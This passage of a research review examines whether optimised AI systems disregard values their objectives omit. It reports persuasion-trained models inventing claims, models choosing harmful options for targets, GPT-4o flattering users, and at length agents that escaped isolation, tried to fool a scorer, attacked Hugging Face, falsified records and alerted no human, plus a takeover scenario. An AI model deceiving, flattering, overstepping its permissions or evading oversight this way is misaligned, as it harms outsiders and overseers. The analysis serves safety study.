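Deception rose in five of the six rows. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the Qwen model's social media posts, about 95% of which still passed the check. For sales and elections, the paper's summary pairs the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another, so the matched figures above are a better guide.

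The extra falsehoods were often minor. One pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The second change seems unlikely to win anyone over, so it looks more like carelessness about accuracy than a plan to deceive. One would expect such carelessness when the reward gives accuracy no weight.

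El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The improvement in persuasion was therefore not limited to the simulated audience. But El and Zou mainly compare trained models with untrained ones, which doesn't separate the effect of rewarding popular messages from the effect of further training in general.

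A follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), uses a setting in which false claims are easier to identify. It draws on records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror and, after each of the prosecutor's three arguments, reports the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward is the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

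After a hundred training steps, Qwen3-4B moved a stubborn juror who started at 10% up by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 49 before training. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 37 to 86. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also invented more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies and found that logical argument was associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation and false information. The reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest, so training could strengthen whichever strategies were easiest to find.

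The researchers also asked the models whether the invented claims were true. Models from later in training were worse at recognising that the same claims were false, even though the claims invented later were more obviously false. Some of the inventions were therefore probably mistakes that the model had become less able to notice, and others were lies, so an objective that ignores truth can produce both.

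Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty in the reward for misaligned strategies. With all three, the small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The penalty gives honesty its own weight, like a positive *w* on human welfare in the earlier formula. The researchers could add this penalty because they knew what the objective had left out and could detect it.

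Other experiments found mostly similar results. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training a bargaining model to maximise only its own gain made it more deceptive, despite a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents drifted towards deception when their only aim was to win. Honest agents could also win, but they needed more forceful rhetoric, and their methods transferred less easily to new settings.

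*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is an exception. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning produced no clear change in deception, and training aimed at honesty reduced lying. Wei and colleagues used twice as many steps, so the fifty-step training may have been too short to show an effect.

The finding that training for approval alone tends to increase deception has therefore held up, but mainly in small open models. There is less evidence about larger ones. Wei and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business. This shows that a recent model was dishonest in pursuit of a target, but not how training for profit would change it.

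### Keeping several goals in balance

A system can be given an objective that includes everything that matters and still not act on it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, without further training, on four simple tasks of 100 steps, with ten runs of each. The models had to harvest a food supply that regrows, hold one quantity near a target, and hold two independent quantities near their targets at once. In the fourth task, they built up two stocks, and each extra unit of a stock was worth less than the one before.

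Both models handled the single target well, but with two goals they often behaved sensibly for a while and then began to pursue only one. In one run, GPT-4o mini was supposed to keep two quantities near 100. After about 30 steps it began consuming more and more of the second, usually adding 5 units to its previous amount. By the end, the first quantity was 3 above its target and the second was 10,978 above. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its effort fairly evenly between two stocks. From the eleventh step it put everything into the first, and it finished with 1,076 units of that stock and 154 of the other. A hint about balancing the goals reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

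These runs look like the paperclip maximiser, except that a paperclip maximiser succeeds at its objective and these models were failing at theirs. The instructions named both goals, and every unit above the target was a failure by the task's rules. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models were copying their own recent actions instead of following the instructions.

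So the experiment provides little evidence about unmentioned features, but it shows that mentioning a goal is not always enough. The paper gives examples of failure but no overall rates, so it is unclear how often this happens. A revision from February 2026 still covers only these two models, which are now very old, so it gives no reason to think current models share the fault.

### When the effective choice harms people

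*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) is designed to test whether a model that makes a harmful choice failed to notice the harm or lacked concern about it. Each scenario gives a model a manager's job and a target, such as a higher crop yield. In 1,428 scenarios, the model chooses between an option that meets the target but harms some people, for instance by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and a safe option that misses the target. In another 1,012 control scenarios, the option that meets the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

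A perfectly indifferent manager would choose the effective option equally often in both sets. The table's last column gives the results when the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because "Nothing else matters".

| Model | Avoided harming people | Chose the effective option when only objects suffered | Avoided harming people after the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% | 1% |
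| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

Qwen3-8B came close to indifference. It failed to choose the safe option in 93% of the scenarios where people could be harmed, and it chose the effective option in 98% of the controls. For GPT-4o the figures were 56% and 97%, so it gave people some weight, though often not enough to outweigh the target. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always protected people, but it usually protected furniture too, so much of its good score may reflect caution about any kind of damage.

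To test whether the models had noticed the harm, the researchers asked them to compare the two options on a scale where 1 meant that the effective option was much more harmful to people and 4 was neutral. Human raters averaged 2.14 for the scenarios with harm to people. Qwen3-8B judged the harm most severely of any model, averaging 1.07, but was also the most willing to choose the harmful option. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest ratings, averaging 2.99. As with the Claude models that recognised blackmail and went ahead, a model could judge an action harmful and still choose it.

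A later test, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), gave agents performance targets instead of multiple-choice questions. Some versions of each scenario tell the agent to produce a particular result, while others only put it under pressure to do so. Across 12 models, the rate of ethical, legal or safety violations ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models were at or above 25%. Some models later judged their own actions to be unethical. The model that scored zero shows that an agent can face a demanding target without breaking the rules, at least in these scenarios. Developers have replaced most of the models in both tests, so the scores reflect the situation in 2025, but it is still useful to test newer models separately on whether they notice harm and whether they avoid it.

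### How much the setting steers the result

A model given the instruction "Nothing else matters" has been told to set *w* to zero, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been obeying its user more than revealing a preference when its harm avoidance fell from 56% to 1%. Even without that sentence, *ManagerBench* scenarios often include a threat to terminate the model or a mention that competitors already use the harmful method. They also offer only two options, so a model cannot suggest giving the farm workers better equipment. Simhi and colleagues chose this design to force models to show a clear priority, but real managers can usually look for a third option.

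Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured how much the format of a test affects the model's behaviour. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the same conflicts between achieving a goal and avoiding harm in several formats, from a question with a one-word answer to a simulated mailbox that the model had to explore. Adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse. Harmful actions became more common when the model had to act through a software tool instead of in free text, and less common when the relevant facts were hidden in the mailbox.

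That last result is less comforting than it sounds. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

P(harmful action) = P(the model resolves the conflict) × P(harmful, if it resolves it)

A model that does harm in 10% of runs may face the choice every time and refuse nine times out of ten, or it may reach the choice in only one run in five and do harm in half of those. In the simulated mailbox, low rates came mostly from runs in which the model never resolved the conflict. A more capable agent might reach the decision more often, and the low rate is weak evidence of what it would do then.

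The victims in all these experiments are imaginary, and Simhi and colleagues found that some answers mentioned the possibility of a test. A model that identifies a scenario as a test might behave better because it is being observed, or worse because nobody will be hurt. The harms are also far smaller than a catastrophe. *ManagerBench* deals with harms such as temporary illness, eviction and job loss, usually for 5% or 15% of the people involved. Every model was more careful when the larger share would suffer, so none ignored people completely. Several were also more likely to cause harm when the benefit was larger.

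Jaipersaud and Creager found a similar trade-off with harms of up to 100 deaths. They had the model rank its goals by importance and the harms by severity, and predicted its choices by adding the two effects on a log-odds scale. This rule explained more than half of the variation across conflicts they had held back for testing. Under this rule, a more important goal multiplies the odds of a harmful choice by the same factor however severe the harm is. If that factor were 2.7, a 1% chance of choosing the harm would become about 2.7%, and a 50% chance would become about 73%.

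## Observation of deployed algorithms: health care, social media and chatbots

The farm workers in those experiments existed only in text, but companies have deployed algorithms that did well on a chosen measure while real people lost something the measure left out. For three cases, there is a fairly good record of what the objective was, what it omitted and what happened when someone changed it.

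### Health care: predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to predict who needs them most. By industry estimates, such software assesses about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products through a large hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

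The software's objective was to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. It did this well for both Black and white patients. Among those with the top 5% of scores, costs in the predicted year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

But the hospital wanted to know who was most ill. The researchers measured illness separately, by counting chronic conditions and checking blood tests and blood pressure. Patients at the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

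The two measures diverged because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. The software did not use race as an input, and the disparity could arise without anyone intending it.

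To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it assumes an ideal algorithm that nobody has built. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

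| What the algorithm predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Even the algorithm that predicted total cost found many very ill people, since the 3% of patients it ranked highest had 10.5% of the chronic conditions. Sicker people usually cost more, so selecting patients by cost did not push illness to its lowest possible level, which is what happens to an unmentioned feature in the omitted-features theorem. The harm came from the remaining gap between cost and illness, and it fell on the patients for whom that gap was widest.

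The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed only the target, to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. This was a trial on existing data, and they hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

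New York regulators called on UnitedHealth Group, which made the algorithm, to stop using it or show that there was no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company defended its product. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* points out that the new target estimates each patient's need more accurately but does nothing about the unequal spending that distorted the old one.

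### Social media: ranking posts by engagement

The recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model raised revenue and engagement until no diversity or community well-being remained. Real platforms also choose posts largely by predicted engagement. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of behaviour, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. People may linger on a post they would rather not have seen, so an objective based on predicted engagement can leave out what they would choose on reflection.

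*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) looked for that difference among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in a random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

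The differences in the table are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied. If the answers followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
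| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it.

Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much the person wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less hostile than the engagement ranking, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users' stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, and they can omit things that matter to a society, such as hearing from political opponents. Civil posts from the other side were perhaps scarce among twenty tweets, and a platform with millions of posts to choose from might find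 some.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment that changed what people saw. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Some alternatives promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one added reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

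The new rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. If X was trying to maximise the time people spent there, it had not reached the maximum that the omitted-features theorem assumes. Below that maximum, people can sometimes recover part of an omitted value without lowering the proxy.

Changing the objective may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not shift their views back. The algorithm had led people to follow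 conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. This may explain why an earlier study with Meta found no political effects, since that study only switched the algorithm off.

A change in political opinion is not in itself a harm, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on well-being or on hostility between the parties. X's owners may also have had aims other than engagement. But the result complicates Milli and colleagues' comparison, because the algorithm may already have influenced which accounts their participants followed.

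These experiments also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so other users had no reason to post differently. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what everyone can read. If so, the total effect would be larger than the experiments suggest, but they cannot measure by how much.

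A chronological feed isn't an obvious remedy. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a survey in which Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has said switching to a chronological feed can halve engagement and makes users much less satisfied. He had a commercial reason to defend the algorithm, since Australia was considering whether to make platforms offer an alternative.

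### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

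OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also notes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

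An invented example illustrates how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Let *v* be the weight on user ratings:

reward = (1 − *v*) × primary signal + *v* × user ratings

The honest answer earns more reward than the flattering one only when *v* is below one third. Above that, the primary signal is still higher for the honest answer but is outweighed. This resembles the proxies described by Cross and colleagues, which include everything people care about but weigh it wrongly. It is a milder version of El and Zou's laboratory experiment, where the audience's approval was the whole reward.

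Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But user approval was also part of the new reward, so a trial that measured approval was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too eager to please. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

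OpenAI gave no figures in either account for how often the model flattered people or how many it harmed, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than in the health-care case. The withdrawal also reversed the whole update, including changes to the model's memory and training data, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user trials went well. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is also a proxy, though probably a better one.

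### Whether the cases apply to more powerful systems

All three cases support the second step of the indifference claim, that optimisation sacrifices what the objective omits, though the sacrifice was partial and some measured effects were small. They support the other two steps much less.

One objection is that the firms, rather than the algorithms, were indifferent. A hospital programme that aims partly to save money has a reason to predict cost, and a platform that sells advertising has a reason to hold people's attention. Ordinary business incentives can explain much of what happened. This is consistent with Russell's version of the claim, since he expects dangerous objectives to come from people in just this way. The objection has more force against using the cases as evidence about what a very capable system would care about, because the health-care software could not have cared about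 patients whatever its target was.

None of these systems planned, either. The hospital software produced a score, and the feed algorithms ranked posts. GPT-4o could reason about a conversation, but OpenAI does not report that it tried to preserve its own behaviour, and the full withdrawal took only about a day. The cases therefore provide no evidence that a system would seek power or resist correction.

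In these cases people noticed a loss and changed the objective, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, but they could do so only because someone had a separate way to measure the loss. The health-care algorithm was working properly when judged by how accurately it predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, as well as the patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely get this much access, because companies usually keep such algorithms private.

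Doctors saw the patients and made the final decisions about many of them, but they corrected only a small part of the algorithm's error. Of the people who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made this share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The social media researchers also had to find their own ways to study the algorithms. Milli and colleagues used browser extensions, as did Stray and colleagues. Gauthier and colleagues used a setting that let people choose between two feeds.

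The flattery episode is a partial exception, because OpenAI found and withdrew the faulty update itself within days. Unlike the hospitals, however, OpenAI had a problem that anyone could see by reading the model's answers. A loss that builds up over years, or that does not show in any single answer, would be harder to catch this way.

People caught all three problems, but that is weak evidence of how often they catch such problems, because nobody can write a case study of an unnoticed harm. Researchers also have less reason to write about proxies that work well, so the cases don't show how often proxies cause harm.

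In each case, people measured the harm after it had begun and could still change the system. After a risk score has been used for years, its manufacturer can still change what it predicts. Such a correction would come too late if the first measurable harm were already irreversible, and it would be impossible if the system could prevent it.

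## Incident investigations: agents that harmed outsiders while pursuing a task

Unlike the hospital software and the social media algorithms, which could only produce scores and rankings, AI agents can act for themselves. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and the agents attacked it to get a passing score rather than out of any hostility towards it.

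Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI's own report has more about the models' training and the company's response.

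### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

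Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used to reach the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

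OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. One agent concluded that its task had no proper solution, then found that it could leave messages for other agents in a system they all used, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw.

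Submitting those flags would have worked. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of each attempt and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent most of the following days trying to fool this scorer, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI did not use one.

They attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, hoping to find records of earlier attempts that would show how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined in. The investigators used AI to classify the reasons that 100 of them gave in their chains of thought, allowing for more than one reason per agent.

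| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. They think about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or records. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to pass, and the table contains no evidence that they were trying to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune,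 2026).

### The harm to Hugging Face and others

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained internal credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. They also used the accounts of people whose credentials had leaked online, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal.

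Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, so Hugging Face noticed the harm before OpenAI did.

The intrusion was serious but very far from a catastrophe. People lost control of some private data, and the companies had to investigate, replace credentials and rebuild systems. The incident is more informative about how agents treat outsiders who have something the agents want than about catastrophic harm itself.

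### What the agents knew and whom they told

Simhi and colleagues had to ask models separately whether they had noticed the harm in a test scenario, but the Hugging Face agents often raised the issue without being asked. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task and found none. Some agents asked themselves whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined the attack. One acknowledged that it was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

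A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to on ethical grounds, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the other agents for consent. One vetoed the idea because it would probably amount to manipulating a real person, and the third agent obeyed.

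No agent tried to alert a human. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. In one, the agent had found exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Others saw no easy way to report a problem and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

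The agents mainly tried to deceive the scorer they imagined and automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about how to deceive people, and that reasoning was weak. In one of the clearest examples, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. However, people may rely on the same records that an automated scorer reads, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified entries that investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

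### Shorthand and sacrifice

The agents wrote their messages as folder names, which limited their length, so they soon developed a shorthand. The first request for help read `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The letters "zz" marked it as a message, "PHASEONE" came from the program the agent had to exploit, and "ARV010841" identified the flaw. "No consumer" meant that the rest of the program discarded whatever the flaw produced, so the flaw could not reveal the flag. Other terms became common as more agents arrived.

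| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Causal | Describes a scorer that checks how an agent obtained its flag |
| Poisoned | Having already seen a flag obtained by cheating, and therefore expecting to fail |
| HOLD | A call to wait before changing something that agents share |
| VETO | An objection intended to stop another agent's plan |
| Permadeath | Losing for good any chance of completing one's own task |

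The messages consisted mostly of English words, unlike the signals in many laboratory experiments on emergent communication, but they were still hard to follow without a lot of context. Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit to OpenAI, when they learned it was an agent's name. The agents were writing under a length limit for readers who already knew the context, which gave them no reason to make the messages clear to anyone else. They don't seem to have chosen the shorthand to keep people out.

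Many of the messages were about experiments that could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. An agent with little working time left might be asked to crash the program it was supposed to exploit, so that others could learn what happened next. One agent received the message `zz/GO_CURRENT_OS1811_MARB_SACRIFICE__YES_if_you_accept_permadeath` and went ahead. Another, KAM1196A, agreed to a similar experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A different agent told it that the result would save hundreds of others and added "please honor commit". KAM1196A reasoned that although its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, fairness required it to keep its word. It appears to have run the experiment.

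These sacrifices were often smaller than they seem, because many of the agents that volunteered were poisoned and expected to fail anyway. But agents also shared discoveries that could not improve their own scores, and passed on their notes as their time ran out. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool when several of them work on one job. It believes this habit spread to agents that had separate tasks and no instructions to help one another.

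### What the investigators could not see

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made a number of mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the attackers' reasoning look better than it was, and that they could not rule out deliberate lies. The investigators also had no opportunity to run experiments on the research model that did most of the damage.

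OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators report that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without a note. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also disclose that some of their judgement calls took account of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

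The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The last question matters most for catastrophic risk, but an investigation of what agents did in one week could not easily have answered it anyway.

### Whether "indifference" is the right word

An indifferent agent can know that an action is wrong, so the agents' awareness of the norm doesn't show that they cared about it. The few agents that limited their own actions are better evidence of concern, since an agent with none would have had no reason to veto a useful email. They may have cared about people, or only about certain rules, and the transcripts don't show which.

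The agents also favoured one another, which the original formula leaves out. A closer description would be

score = objective + *w* × human welfare + *v* × other agents' success

where *v* was clearly positive for many agents and *w* was at most small. A paperclip maximiser would help others only when this produced more paperclips. These agents sometimes helped at their own expense, so they were not single-minded maximisers of their own scores. If OpenAI's explanation is right, training gave them something like concern for others without anyone planning it, but the others were AI agents and not the people at Hugging Face.

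Christiano's argument about very slight concern applies to a system that would lose almost nothing by sparing people. The Hugging Face agents believed that leaving the company alone meant giving up a promising way to pass, and whatever concern they had was usually too weak to stop them. Their behaviour is consistent with his argument, but it also supports his worry about the period when a system still needs things that people have. Their interest in credentials and infrastructure fits instrumental convergence, but the agents that gave up their own runs do not fit its prediction that agents will try to keep themselves running.

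Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses "recklessness" for a similar failing in the company's own models, and defines it as a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal. That is probably the better word for most of the Hugging Face agents, since it allows that they had some concern for outsiders but gave the goal more weight.

### A failure of training or of security

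OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating had increased as training went on and had sometimes been rewarded. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular value, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gained control of the machine it was working on and changed the time. The training procedure rewarded the result without taking into account the boundary the agent had crossed, which made similar behaviour more likely.

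Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model in the same class as its Opus models on 80 real training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside companies to succeed. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This is stronger evidence about causes than either incident report, because the researchers changed the training and compared the results. It shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it was the only cause at OpenAI. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the sole cause of such incidents.

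Others see the incident mainly as a failure of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the alarms that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents had begun leaving one another notes during training in May. On 27 June staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents set up their new message board the next day.

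Better containment would very probably have protected Hugging Face, and clearer instructions might have too. When OpenAI gave a model the software and instructions from its coding product in preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, great persistence and contact between agents all at once. That description is fair, but the company's review found each of these conditions in training during the preceding months.

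The security explanation accounts for how the agents could reach Hugging Face, and the training explanation for why they were willing to attack it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. The agents' willingness matters more for the indifference claim, because containment protects people from an indifferent system only while it holds, and these agents got past it partly by finding previously unknown flaws.

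### Cotra's warning

Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, drew a much more alarming conclusion. She wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cases of cheating known six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company without permission.

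In the scenario Cotra fears, these copies would weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, until the agents effectively controlled both the company and the development of their successors. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. Cotra thinks the first step might be possible within six months, but she does not predict that all of this would happen by then. She also worries that later groups of agents would hide their activity better, so people might not get another warning as clear.

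Some details of the incident support her. Projects on the message board outlasted the agents that started them, because those agents handed over their notes. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the same internal system. No human had arranged for one model to continue another's work.

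The largest gap in the argument concerns the agents' goals. A passing score is a small, temporary goal, and many agents were willing to end their own runs for that score or for their peers. To take over a company, agents would have to pursue a much longer-lasting goal and hide it from people, which these agents rarely tried to do. Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a scorer. Her forecast therefore depends on agents' goals changing as well as their abilities growing, and one incident is not enough to show how quickly either will happen.

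### Unintended actions by Claude models

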